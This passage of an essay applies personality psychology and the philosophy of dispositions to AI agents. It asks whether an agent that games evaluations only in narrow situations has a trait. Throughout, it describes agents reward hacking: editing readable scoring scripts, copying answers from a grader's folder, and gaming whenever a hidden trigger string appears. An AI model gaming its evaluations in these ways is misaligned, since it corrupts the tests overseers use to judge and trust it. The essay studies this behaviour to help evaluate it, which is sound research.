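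The same calculation fails for Agent A, which games 20% of runs in every situation. Its standardised score would be 0 everywhere, and a flat profile has no variance to correlate. In a real test, chance would add small bumps to the profile, and profile stability would average about zero. Low profile stability can therefore mean that an individual is erratic or that it behaves the same way everywhere.

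The result also depends on the comparison group. If every agent gamed readable scripts and nothing else, Agent B would match the norm in all five situations. Its pattern would then be an effect of the situation and would not distinguish Agent B from the other agents.

### What the camp study found

The children's average profile stabilities were clearly above zero. The researchers also repeated the calculation with only the three unpleasant situations, to see whether the children distinguished among those as well as between pleasant and unpleasant ones.

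| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |

All the figures for five situations were statistically significant. The figures for whining and prosocial talk were not significant when only the unpleasant situations were included. The researchers could not calculate a five-situation figure for physical aggression because only one child all summer became physically aggressive when an adult praised them.

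Two children illustrate the differences. Child 9 (profile stability 0.89) was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when a peer was friendly. Child 28 (profile stability 0.49) was most aggressive, relative to the norm, when a peer was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning.

Observers also judged how well each child fitted a type such as "the friendly child" or "the aggressive child". Their judgements were related to the shape of the child's profile as well as to the child's average. People therefore seem to use ordinary trait words partly to describe patterns, which matters for Epstein's argument that averages recover what people mean by those words.

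### How strong the evidence is

A single child's profile stability is weak evidence because it is a correlation over only five points. Two unrelated sets of five random scores will correlate at 0.49 or more about one time in five, and at 0.89 or more about one time in fifty. With three situations, half of all chance correlations are above 0.7 or below -0.7. The case therefore depends on the averages over many children.

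Those averages are modest. By the rough formula above, about half of the variation within a child's verbal aggression profile was lasting, but only about a fifth of the variation for prosocial talk. Doubling the number of occasions in each sample would raise the averages to about 0.64 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for prosocial talk, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. Patterns also take more data to measure than overall averages do. To know an agent's gaming rate in each of five situations as precisely as its overall average, a tester needs about five times as many runs.

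A single general trait could also produce a stable profile. Suppose that teasing brings out strong differences in aggressiveness and praise brings out hardly any. A generally aggressive child would then be far above the norm after teasing and close to it after praise, in both samples, without having any personal pattern. Standardising doesn't fully remove this effect. But the effect would put the peak in the same situation for every aggressive child, and Children 9 and 28 peaked in different situations. Mischel and Shoda chose these two children as illustrations, so their profiles can't show how common such differences were.

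Both samples also came from the same six weeks of one summer, with much the same adults and children present. If Child 28 reacted badly to friendly approaches because of a few particular campers, the pattern might not have held at another camp.

### The theory of what produces the pattern

Mischel and Shoda's 1995 theory tries to explain how one unchanging personality could produce such changeable behaviour. They describe personality as a network with five kinds of parts:

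- encodings, which are the categories a person uses to interpret events
- expectations and beliefs
- feelings
- goals and values
- abilities and plans for action

A feature of the situation activates some of these, and they activate or suppress others until the person acts. For example, a patient waiting for medical test results notices something she interprets as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, so she looks for further signs of danger. She comes to believe that she can do nothing about the threat, which makes her more anxious and leads her to expect the worst. Her anxiety and expectations together activate her defensive plans. Another patient in the same waiting room might not interpret the same thing as a threat, or might feel able to cope with it.

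People differ in how easily each part becomes active and in how the parts connect. The theory assumes that these connections stay much the same across situations, although learning or biological change can alter them. The active parts vary between situations, so a person's behaviour can change sharply while the network stays the same.

The theory also allows one network to produce behaviour that looks contradictory. In Mischel and Shoda's example, a man who is highly sensitive to rejection may become controlling or violent when his partner pays attention to someone else, yet be unusually tender when he is courting a new partner or about to lose the present one. His average kindness would describe neither behaviour. Mischel and Shoda treat both as genuine and seek to explain them by what he wants and fears.

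To show that such a network could work as they claimed, they simulated 100 individuals on a computer. The individuals had different connection strengths but met the same 15 situations. The average profile stability was 0.66, and 90 of the 100 individuals had a stability above 0.20. They note that the exact size means little because it depends on how much randomness they put in.

More surprisingly, the simulated individuals also differed in their average level of the behaviour across the 15 situations, although no part of any network represented a general tendency towards it. Averages like those Epstein measured can therefore arise from many specific connections alone. The simulation shows only that this explanation is possible, and gives no evidence that real people are built this way.

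### Students who thought they were consistent

In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that studies found little consistency in behaviour across situations because they included people to whom the trait did not apply. If so, people who considered themselves consistent in a trait such as friendliness should behave more consistently across situations than people who did not. Early results gave this some support. But in the Carleton College study, which had 63 students and many observations of conscientious behaviour, those who called themselves consistent were not significantly more consistent from one situation to another.

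Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the Carleton data to calculate profile stabilities. The average was close to 0.5 among students who saw themselves as consistent and trivial among those who saw themselves as variable. The first group may have been right, if by "consistent" they meant that they reliably behaved one way in the library and another in the dormitory.

This is less independent support for the theory than it may appear. Mischel and Philip Peake had already found in the same data that students who thought themselves consistent behaved more stably within each type of situation. If a student's behaviour in the library and behaviour in the dormitory both stay the same over a semester, so does the difference between them. The higher profile stability therefore largely follows from the earlier finding, though it still counts against the view that this kind of self-knowledge is an illusion.

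### Later studies of adults

Several later studies found signatures in adults, though few observed behaviour directly. *Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009) directly observed youth baseball coaches and compared half-innings in which their team was winning, losing or nearly level. Most coaches had stable, distinctive patterns in how much support and instruction they gave.

How much players liked a coach was related to particular patterns, such as being supportive when winning or punitive when losing, while his overall rates of support, instruction and punishment explained little of it. This study is the closest later parallel to the camp study, because the observers recorded behaviour in everyday conditions and compared patterns directly with averages. With only three situations, however, an individual coach's profile is easy to match by chance.

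In a 2008 paper summarised by Zuroff and colleagues, Fournier and colleagues studied how adults behave towards other people. Differences between people's averages accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in dominance, submissiveness, quarrelsomeness and agreeableness. The rest came from the general effects of situations and from signatures, which were stable over time. These results support both Epstein and Mischel, because averages and the other sources each accounted for about half of the variation.

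Zuroff and colleagues quantified signatures on their own. They asked four groups of young adults, 980 people in all, how self-critical or self-compassionate they were in eight areas of life, such as work, friendships and finances. Each group answered one questionnaire.

| Measure | Differences between people's averages | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of variation | 29% (self-compassion) | 13.7% (self-compassion) |
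| Highest share of variation | 46.5% (self-reassurance) | 26% (self-criticism) |

Some students also rated their emotions. Those who were more self-critical in one area than their own average and the norm for that area would predict tended to report worse feelings there. But because the participants described all eight areas in a single sitting, the results show that people describe themselves differently in different areas, not that the differences last.

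In *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations*, Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues tested whether such differences recur. They give the example of someone who is always first on the dance floor at conference dinners. Colleagues who meet this person only at conferences can't tell whether the person is generally outgoing or only behaves this way at conference dinners. The researchers therefore measured people's general traits by questionnaire, removed the part of the behaviour that the traits predicted, and tested whether the remainder was similar in a second situation. In four studies with 671 participants, the amount that recurred depended on how similar the situations were. An imprecise questionnaire would leave some of the general trait's effect in the remainder, but that alone wouldn't explain why similarity between situations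 mattered.

Other researchers describe the pattern as a slope. For each person, they plot a feeling or behaviour against some feature of the situation, such as how demanding a task is, and fit a line. One person's conscientiousness may rise steeply with the demands of the work while another's hardly changes. *Personality dynamics at work*, a study of 346 professionals in Australia by Beckmann, Birney and colleagues, found that these slopes were relatively stable over time and between everyday work and laboratory-like sessions. But the slopes and other measures of variability predicted few of the outcomes the researchers examined, and predictions that held in one setting often failed in the other.

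### Patterns that are hard to explain

The hardest part of this later work is explaining the signatures. In *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024) showed 62 pictures to 622 people and 62 first-person videos to another 818, and asked how they would feel and act in each situation. Because everyone saw the same material, differences in the lives people led could not affect the results. The interaction between person and situation was large, and people also differed considerably in how they responded to particular features of situations.

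But when the researchers tried to predict these reactions from standard personality traits, the effects were very small. The combination of an extraverted person and a sociable situation added little to what the trait and the situation predicted separately. In *Cultural differences in the personality triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues looked for similar effects among 15,221 people in 61 countries, each of whom described one situation from daily life. The combined effects of trait and situation were again small, and less often significant than the separate effects. Because each person described only one situation, this larger study could not measure anyone's own pattern, but it makes it less likely that the small effects in the first study were peculiar to Western samples.

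These results pose a problem for Mischel and Shoda's claim that patterns lead to explanations. People's reactions do differ, but researchers usually have to observe a person's reactions to learn what they are. The theory allows for this because it attributes patterns to a network of beliefs and goals, which five broad trait scores may describe very poorly. But to support the theory, researchers would have to measure those beliefs and goals and use them to predict the pattern before observing it.

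Two other limits apply. *Idiographic Traits* reports that individuals have their own personality structures, but that these remain consistent over time for only some people. It may therefore be wrong to ask whether signatures in general are stable. *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project description from the German Research Foundation (DFG), points out that research on the links between situations and behaviour has relied almost entirely on one method at a time, often self-report. If the same person rates both the situation and their own behaviour, a bad mood could make the situation seem more hostile and the behaviour seem worse, and so create a link between the two ratings.

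### What the theory would require of an agent

Agent B would easily pass the test that the campers took, but Mischel and Shoda's theory asks for more than a stable profile.

A tester would also have to classify situations by the features that affect the agent's behaviour. When o3 copied answers from the grader's folder in Thaman's experiment, "a log-analysis task with the grader's folder present" was only a nominal description of the situation. o3 may have been responding to the answers being within reach, or merely to an unexplained file that looked useful. If it was the answers, o3 should also copy them from a cache in an unrelated task, and be less interested in files that don't contain them. If it was the useful-looking file, o3 should open harmless files just as readily. Agents in these runs tended to treat the folder as a convenience, so a tester who labels the situation "an opportunity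 to cheat" may be using a category that has no effect on the behaviour. Mischel and Shoda warn that profiles become unstable and meaningless when researchers choose features that matter only to themselves.

The theory also requires that the pattern come from an organised system. Mischel and Shoda contrast their view with early behaviourism, in which a stimulus simply triggers a response. They describe the network by what its parts do, not by their physical structure, so the theory isn't restricted to brains. An agent would need something that functions as interpretations, expectations and goals, and the connections among these would also have to help explain its behaviour when it isn't gaming. A single link from "readable script" to "edit the script" would produce an equally stable profile without any such system.

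If such a system exists, narrow repairs may not last. Mischel and Shoda argue that therapy which changes only the situation that causes trouble, or only the troublesome behaviour, can leave the underlying network ready to respond to similar situations. If Agent B's gaming comes from such a network, hiding the scoring script should stop the gaming only until another situation activates the network in the same way.

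## The view that a habit tied to narrow contexts is not a trait

Some philosophers accept that people behave in stable but narrow patterns, yet deny that such patterns amount to character. The best known are John Doris and Gilbert Harman, who in the late 1990s used psychology experiments to argue against a tradition in ethics that goes back to Aristotle. In that tradition, a virtue such as courage is a lasting disposition, and someone who has it will act bravely on a sinking ship even if nobody has ever seen them on one. Doris and Harman thought that few people, if any, have such dispositions, a position known as situationism.

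### Doris and the dime

Doris (1998) opens *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* with a 1972 experiment by the psychologists Isen and Levin. As people left a phone booth in a shopping plaza, a woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in their path. Some had just found a dime that the experimenters had left in the coin return. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who didn't find one.

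Each caller took part only once, so nobody saw the same person both with and without a dime. If the two groups were otherwise alike, though, the gap between 87.5% and 4% means that at least 83% of such callers would help after finding a dime but not otherwise. Doris objects that although many callers behaved well, their behavior seemed to depend on a dime, which has no bearing on whether a stranger needs help.

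His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call someone compassionate is to expect compassionate behaviour across many different situations that call for it, including difficult ones.
2. Only behaviour with that kind of consistency would be good evidence for the trait.
3. When researchers observe behaviour systematically, they usually find that it changes with the situation, often for trivial reasons.
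4. So there is good reason to doubt that most people have such traits.

This view depends on the demand for consistency. Without it, the same findings would show that people have a great many narrow traits. Doris acknowledges that someone may reliably help when she finds a dime and reliably fail to help when she doesn't, and he calls such tendencies local traits. He labels this one "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate".

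In his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris accepts that behaviour is stable over time and doubts only its consistency across situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses temperance to illustrate the consistency he requires. To count as temperate, a person who eats moderately at restaurants would also have to show moderation at home, at airports, with drink and with sex.

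This is a stricter standard than the psychologists' correlations, which only measure whether people keep their rank. If a dime raised every caller's chance of helping by the same amount, the callers would keep their ranks, but Doris would still count most of them as inconsistent.

Doris also doubts that a person's local traits fit together morally. Someone may be honest in one kind of test and dishonest in another. He calls such a personality fragmented, but he thinks one could still predict a good deal of what a person will do from a fairly complete list of their local traits. Mischel and Shoda say something similar about if-then signatures. They and Doris disagree mostly about whether such a list describes a person's character or replaces the idea of character.

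By this standard, Agent B, which games every task with a readable scoring script and no others, has only a local trait. But Doris also advises that the safest prediction is usually that a person will do what most others would do in the same situation. That advice would work badly for someone testing the group of five agents with five different triggers. In every situation, four of the five work honestly, so a tester who always predicted honest work would be right 80% of the time but would miss every case of gaming. A list of the agents' local traits would let the tester predict all of those cases.

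### How good the experiments are

The dime study has had replication problems, according to the encyclopedia, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Situationists also often cite a 1969 experiment in which people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. But in 2019, Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places and found that at least one bystander stepped in about 91% of the time. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so the recordings show that at least one person in a crowd of strangers usually helps, but not that most people do.

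The philosopher Mark Alfano argues in *A plague on both your houses* that the most troubling findings, in which smells, wording or other trivial details seem to govern what people do, are also the ones that replicate worst. In his view, the remaining evidence shows that situations matter because of features that give people reasons. He cites research on eight such features, including whether there is a job to be done and whether it is possible to deceive someone. Together, the eight features accounted for between 24% and 74% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 3% to 18% for the five standard personality traits.

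These figures support Doris's claim that situations explain more than broad traits do. They give much less support to the idea that trivial details determine behaviour. Unlike a dime found in a phone booth, a readable scoring script bears directly on how to get a high score. An agent that games when the script is readable and works honestly when it isn't may be responding to an opportunity, like a shoplifter who steals when the guard goes to lunch. Nobody would excuse the shoplifter because he doesn't steal all the time.

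### Harman's stronger claim

Harman went further than Doris. In the abstract of a 1999 paper, listed on PhilArchive, he wrote that there is "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense". He argued that people's belief in traits is not a good reason to think traits exist, because it rests on what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to credit an act to character and overlook the circumstances. He compared people who are sure of traits from personal experience to psychotherapists who are sure, from experience alone, that their own methods work.

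Even if people do make this mistake, the conclusion follows only if their impressions are the best evidence available. Harman thinks they are, because he takes personality psychology to study what people believe about personality, and social psychology to study whether those beliefs are true. This is a poor description of the field, since Epstein and Mischel both collected records of behaviour, though they disagreed about what those records showed.

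Ten years later, in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) no longer thought that psychology showed there were no traits, only that it undermined people's confidence that traits obviously exist. He also noted that "trait" might mean a regularity in what someone actually does, or might include what they would do in circumstances they never meet. He found it more reasonable to believe in regularities in actual behavior.

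He illustrates the difference with the citizens of Nazi Germany who did not resist the persecution of the Jews. People living in Connecticut at the time might have behaved no better in Germany. If traits are only actual regularities, those Germans had a vice that the people in Connecticut lacked.

This view is at least arguable for people, since nobody can rerun a life in another country, but it has an odd consequence for software. Suppose a developer makes two exact copies of Agent B and gives one only tasks with readable scripts and the other only tasks with hidden ones. On the regularity reading, the first copy is a gamer and the second is not, although the copies are identical and each would behave as the other does if they swapped tasks. A tester who wants to know what an agent will do after release needs the other meaning, which Harman distrusts.

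### A name for past acts

A sceptic can also argue that traits explain nothing. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, accept that this follows from their view that a disposition only summarises past acts. On their view, saying that Mary made her latest rude remark because she is arrogant doesn't explain the remark, since the remark is one of the acts that "arrogant" summarises.

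The same goes for an agent. Suppose a tester finds that a model copied its answers from the grader's folder in 40 of 50 runs and concludes that it did so because it is a gamer. Calling the model a gamer repeats what the tester already knew about the 40 runs and doesn't explain why any of them happened.

The label has some use even on Buss and Craik's account. It compares the individual with a norm and groups acts that look quite different, as "gaming" covers both copying an answer file and rewriting a checking program. It also supports a forecast, like the one an insurer makes from a driver's past claims. But if every run so far had a hidden script, then on this view Agent B and an agent that never games anything have the same disposition until one of them finds a readable script.

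Buss and Craik think that a summary of someone's acts leaves something to explain. They compare a dominant person with a brittle glass. The glass's molecular structure explains why it shatters, and genes or social roles may explain why the person takes charge after an accident. They treat finding a regularity and explaining it as separate tasks. (Some philosophers identify the glass's brittleness with the bonding of its molecules, so for them naming the disposition already points to a cause.) The act-frequency view therefore doesn't support the claim that nothing lies behind an agent's record. It only rules out explaining the record by the trait word that summarizes it.

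### Gaming as a shortcut

Together, these arguments make a strong case that an AI agent's narrow habit is not a trait. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for a particular act, such as opening a file that contains the answers. If the agent then does the same wherever it finds such a file but works honestly everywhere else, it has learned a shortcut that raises its score only because of an accident in how one setting was built. A general tendency to cheat would have shown up in other settings too. On this view, the fault is in the setting, so the remedy is to repair the setting.

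Some of the evidence fits this view well. In Thaman's experiment, removing one folder was enough to make o3 work honestly. The early version of o3 that METR tested gamed one task every time but rarely gamed the tasks in another suite.

The advice is also sound, and Doris argues for it well. He imagines that a flirtatious colleague invites a married person to dinner while the person's spouse is away. Someone who trusts their own character will go and may regret it, while someone who accepts situationism will stay at home. Doris thinks confidence in character often leads people into trouble, and he points to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. People whom Milgram asked only to predict their own behaviour expected to stop at around 150 volts on average, and none expected to go past 300. In one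 standard version of the experiment, 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts.

A developer who is sure that a model is honest may leave the scoring script where the model can read it, relying on the model's character instead of removing the opportunity to cheat. Labeling a model dishonest also carries a risk. Harman cites the political theorist Russell Hardin's observation that people who blame a war on ethnic hatred tend to conclude that nothing can be done, while those who look at how the conflict arose may see ways to end it. Developers who write off a model as a cheat could likewise overlook a leak that they could quickly fix.

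None of this requires the sceptic's view of traits. A developer who thinks the model has a thoroughly bad character should also hide the script, and more urgently. Only the sceptic, though, expects the gaming to stop afterwards, which assumes that the agent works honestly everywhere else. Testers usually know this about only a handful of settings, chosen before anyone knew what the trigger was. The habit can also persist after the repair, as it did when nearly all the models in Gui's cleaned environment searched for leaks. The sceptic may be right that searching for leaks in hard coding tasks is another local habit, but it extends to tasks with no leaks, so it is broader than the shortcut the sceptic began with.

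The sceptic's conclusion is also less reassuring than it seems, because Doris's standard applies to virtues as well as vices. If gaming in one kind of situation is too narrow a habit to make an agent dishonest, then honest work in four kinds is too narrow to make it honest either. Agent B would have neither trait, and a developer could not rely on it to work honestly in a sixth kind of situation.

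### The reply from meaning

Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell, who both defend virtue, argue that the sceptics group situations wrongly. Both start from Mischel and Shoda's theory that a person responds to a situation as they interpret it. They conclude that researchers should compare situations that have, as Snow puts it, similar meanings for the subject, rather than situations that look alike to an observer.

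Russell (2015), in *Arystotelesowska teoria cnoty*, the Polish version of an article on Aristotle's theory of virtue, gives the example of a coin on a table in an empty room. One man leaves it there because he thinks of it as someone's property. Another pockets it because he thinks "finders keepers", as he might with a coin on the pavement. An observer would say that the two men faced the same situation and that one was honest and the other dishonest. Russell says this classification reveals more about the observer than about either man. The second man did not see the coin as a chance to steal. It would be fairly safe to predict from this one act that he would keep a lost umbrella, but rash to predict that he would cheat in an exam.

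Behaviour that varies across situations may still reflect a consistent trait. In *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues*, Russell (2009) locates the consistency of a virtue in a person's strategies for adjusting to situations, and does not expect the same outward behaviour everywhere. According to Alfano's review, *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, Russell sorts virtues by their characteristic reasons, which gives him a test for when two narrow traits are really one. Aristotle, for example, lists magnificence, which is giving on a grand public scale, separately from generosity. But anyone who gives in order to provide abundantly for their people also has the generous person's reason, which is to help when they can, so magnificence is a special case of generosity.

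The test carries over to agents, if they have anything that works as a reason. Suppose an agent copies answers from a folder in one setting and rewrites a checking program in another. These acts are one habit if the agent does both because either will produce the score. But if it opens the folder because it opens every unexplained folder, and edits the checker because the checker looks broken, they are two habits, and perhaps neither should be called gaming.

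### What the sceptic can still say

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mischel and Shoda's theory allows for broad traits without implying that anyone has them. Its example of a broad trait is a fear of rats, tied to beliefs about disease and a wish to avoid it, which would make a person run from a rat in a bedroom, an office or a swimming pool. But a person's network might equally consist of many small clusters, each responding to one kind of situation. That person's if-then signatures would be just as stable, and Doris would call them local traits.

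Even a broad pattern need not rest on anything like a value. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suggested in 2005 that people in the famous bystander and electric-shock experiments failed to act because they were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. If so, the same motive explains both the bystanders' passivity and the participants' obedience. This partly supports the sceptic, since fear of embarrassment is not a virtue and people with very different morals may share it. But it also counts against the sceptic, because such a fear would be a broad disposition with one cause, which observers missed because they were scoring everyone for compassion.

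The reply from meaning may also be too easy. If researchers decide which situations mean the same to someone after seeing what that person did, they can make almost any record look consistent. Suppose Agent B games readable scripts but ignores a cache of answers in another task. A defender could say that the agent didn't interpret the cache as a way to score. Without independent evidence of how the agent interpreted it, nothing could count against that defence. Alfano accuses many defenders of virtue of retreating in this way, and says that Russell openly calls his own theory unfalsifiable. Researchers can avoid the charge by predicting the pattern before observing it, which Mischel and Shoda's theory requires anyway.

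One remaining question is how wide a trigger must be before the habit it sets off counts as a trait. An agent's trigger could be a file with one particular name, any scoring script it can read, or anything that lets it score without doing the work. The first is a quirk and the last is roughly what people mean by a tendency to game, but Doris's argument doesn't establish where to draw the line between them.

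The other question is whether the pattern has a single cause, which can't be determined just from how many contexts trigger it. One agent might game its score almost everywhere because it picked up a hundred unrelated tricks in training. Another might be disposed to pursue the score by any means that works, but game it only when it can read the script because it has not yet had any other way to do so.

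## Can a disposition have a trigger built into it?

Philosophers who study dispositions in general ask what it takes for a thing to be disposed to respond in a certain way. They mostly write about glasses, poisons and electrical wires, but their answers also bear on whether a habit like Agent B's is a disposition at all. That question comes before the question of whether the habit should be called a trait.

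### The simple conditional account

The traditional account, as David Lewis states it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), is roughly that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if it would give that response were it to undergo the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it. On this account every disposition has a trigger, because the definition includes a stimulus. Agent B is disposed to game when it can read the scoring script, because it would game if it could read the script.

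The word "would" matters here because a plain if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the problem in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted to do without "would". But then an iron pot that nobody ever puts under stress would count as fragile, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) point out in *Dispositions and Powers*. The version with "would" depends on what would happen if someone did strike the pot or the glass. A glass that nobody ever strikes is therefore still fragile, and Agent B keeps its disposition through a year of hidden scripts.

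### Finks and masks

Lewis rejects the simple account because of an argument C. B. Martin published in 1994. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that makes it go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct electricity when touched. But if a conductor touched it, the wire would go dead and no current would flow. Philosophers call such a device a fink. A fink can also do the reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact.

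The example is fairly realistic, since a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing. An agent could also have a fink if its scaffold switched to a more honest model whenever the agent opened a scoring script.

Lewis describes a stranger case, in which a sorcerer likes one glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. He then repairs the simple account by requiring that the thing have some internal property which, if it lasted long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In an agent, that property would presumably lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

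Masks cause a different problem because they block a disposition's effect but leave the disposition in place, whereas a fink removes the disposition. Alexander Bird, who calls masks antidotes, gave the example in 1998 of a poison taken with its antidote. Packing material likewise stops a fragile glass from breaking. Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the packed glass keeps its internal structure when struck and still doesn't break.

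Lewis would put the missing condition into the stimulus, and say that a poison is disposed to kill someone who swallows it *without the antidote*. He suspects that this and talk of masks may only be different "styles of book-keeping". Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that the list of conditions would never end. A fragile vase might not break if someone strikes it very slowly, in a vat of honey, or with something soft. People who understand the word "fragile" haven't learned any such list.

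### A suitable proportion of cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that conditional accounts face five more problems, even after philosophers adjust them for finks and masks. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* explains several of them. One involves a very sturdy concrete block with a single weak spot. If it lands on one particular corner, at the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. The block satisfies an exact conditional about breaking, but nobody would call it fragile. Another problem is that one vase can be more fragile than another, while a conditional is only true or false.

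Manley and Wasserman's solution is to consider many cases at once:

A thing is disposed to respond under a certain condition if and only if it would respond in some suitable proportion of the cases where that condition holds.

On Manley and Wasserman's account, one vase is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the ways someone could drop it. A crystal glass would break in most of them, while a concrete block with a single weak spot might break in only one. The account also allows for dispositions that show only some of the time. Their example is Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and would do so on about a third of evenings. Some dispositions have no particular trigger. A talkative man talks when he is happy or sad, in company or alone, so the relevant cases are situations of any kind.

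A disposition concerns what would happen in possible situations, which may differ from the ones that occur. Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe fine Ming vases whose owners must by law keep them in protective cases. The vases may break less often than kitchen tumblers and still be more fragile.

It also matters what counts as one case. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however it falls. If a case is a type of fall, with a certain height and surface, the object would definitely break in zero percent of cases, although it is obviously fragile. Vetter instead treats each case as one complete course of events, in which the object either breaks or doesn't. It then breaks in 99% of cases. For an agent, this means counting single runs instead of kinds of task.

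Vetter mainly objects to the word "suitable". A typical fragile glass might break in 70% of falls, but in less than 1% of all situations, because glasses spend most of their time in cupboards. For Fred the figure is about a third. If the required share can be almost anything, the definition hardly restricts what counts as a disposition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises a further difficulty. There are infinitely many possible cases, so nobody can find a proportion by counting. Some cases must also matter more than others. People who test agents settle this in practice when they choose their tasks.

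### Four agents

Two more agents help show where the accounts differ. The string agent games every task if its instructions contain one meaningless string of characters, and otherwise works honestly. The restrained agent is like Agent B, but it obeys an instruction to leave scoring scripts alone.

| Agent | Condition C | Would it game if C held? | Share of C-cases it games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Any of the five situations | It might | 20% |
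| Agent B | Script readable | Yes | 100% |
| Agent B | Any of the five situations | Not in general | 20% |
| String agent | String present | Yes | 100% |
| String agent | Any task | Not in general | Near 0% |
| Restrained agent | Script readable, instruction present | No | 0% |
| Restrained agent | Script readable, instruction absent | Yes | 100% |

The two accounts agree about Agent B and the string agent as long as C specifies the trigger. Neither requires the trigger to make sense, so the string agent is as strongly disposed to game when it sees its string as Agent B is when it can read the script. If C is any task at all, the string agent looks like the concrete block with one weak corner, except that the block is unlikely to land on that corner, while someone who knows the string can use it whenever they like.

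The accounts differ on Agent A. On the simple account, it has no disposition to game, because there is no situation in which it would definitely game. The result is even odder under the common assumption that a conditional is true whenever both halves are true, because Agent A would then have the disposition during the runs it games and lack it during identical runs it doesn't game.

A defender of the simple account could say that Agent A would have a 20% *chance* of gaming, which is true in every run. But Vetter objects that a similar move describes a disposition to have a chance of breaking rather than a disposition to break. The proportion account handles Agent A more naturally, if gaming 20% of runs is enough for a disposition to game. A developer who would withdraw an agent for gaming one run in a hundred will think 20% is enough.

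The restrained agent is a harder case, because "script readable" covers runs with and without the instruction. On the proportion account, the agent is disposed to game readable scripts if enough of those runs lack the instruction. How many lack it depends partly on whether the instruction is part of the agent or part of its situation.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, discuss a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a safety mechanism that drops rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not. They also compare two men, one of whom adds the enzyme he lacks to his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme is only an antidote. The other man isn't intolerant, because his body makes the enzyme.

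By this reasoning, an instruction that a user types into one task is like the added enzyme, and the agent remains disposed to game. An instruction in the scaffold is part of the agent, so the agent has no such disposition, although the model inside it does. Lauren Ashwell argues against this division in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010). Ashwell thinks that if there are masks at all, some can be internal to the thing whose disposition they block. A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin seems to be an example, because it is still poisonous even though it is harmless to swallow whole.

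Both sides can agree that the model would game if someone deleted the instruction. A tester who says so directly gives a developer what they need to know, whichever side is right about the berry.

### Narrow and broad dispositions

The table has two entries for Agent B because there are two dispositions it might have. The narrow one is to game when the scoring script is readable, which is the kind of tendency Doris calls a local trait. The broad one is simply to game.

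Agent B games 100% of the time when it can read the script and 0% of the time when it can't. We would expect this difference if the agent had the narrow disposition, so it isn't evidence against that disposition. Honest work with a readable script would be evidence against it, provided nothing was stopping the agent from gaming, and so would gaming just as often with the script hidden.

The same swing does count against the broad disposition, because the agent didn't game in four of the five situations. How much it counts depends on whether the agent could have gamed in those four. A fragile glass can survive a year in a cupboard, and if an agent has no way to game a task, doing it honestly is little evidence about its disposition. But Agent B could have gamed in all four, so its honest runs are stronger evidence against the broad disposition, much as surviving a fall is evidence that a glass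 isn't fragile.

Testers can easily establish a narrow disposition, one with a specific trigger, and then report a broad one. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek argues that finks refute a conditional account of a word like "live", but not of an explicit phrase that names its trigger, such as "disposed to conduct electricity when touched". Words for AI behaviour often leave the trigger open, as "live" does. For example, the definition of a propensity that Romero and colleagues adopt mentions no trigger.

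Vetter goes further and proposes removing triggers from the definition. Ordinary words like "fragile" and "soluble" name only the response, so perhaps a fragile thing is just one that breaks in a large enough share of all possible cases. On this view, as on Epstein's, Agents A and B are equally disposed to game if the five situations have equal weight.

Vetter acknowledges that a person's disposition to sneeze when near flowers is a difficult case. The flowers seem essential to that disposition, and mentioning them is useful because the person then knows what to avoid. Manley and Wasserman hold that any account of dispositions should explain why people who know that a thing is fragile handle it with care. A developer who knows only that Agent B is disposed to game to a degree of 20% has no reason to hide the script. This is a good reason to keep triggers in the description, even if some dispositions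 lack them.

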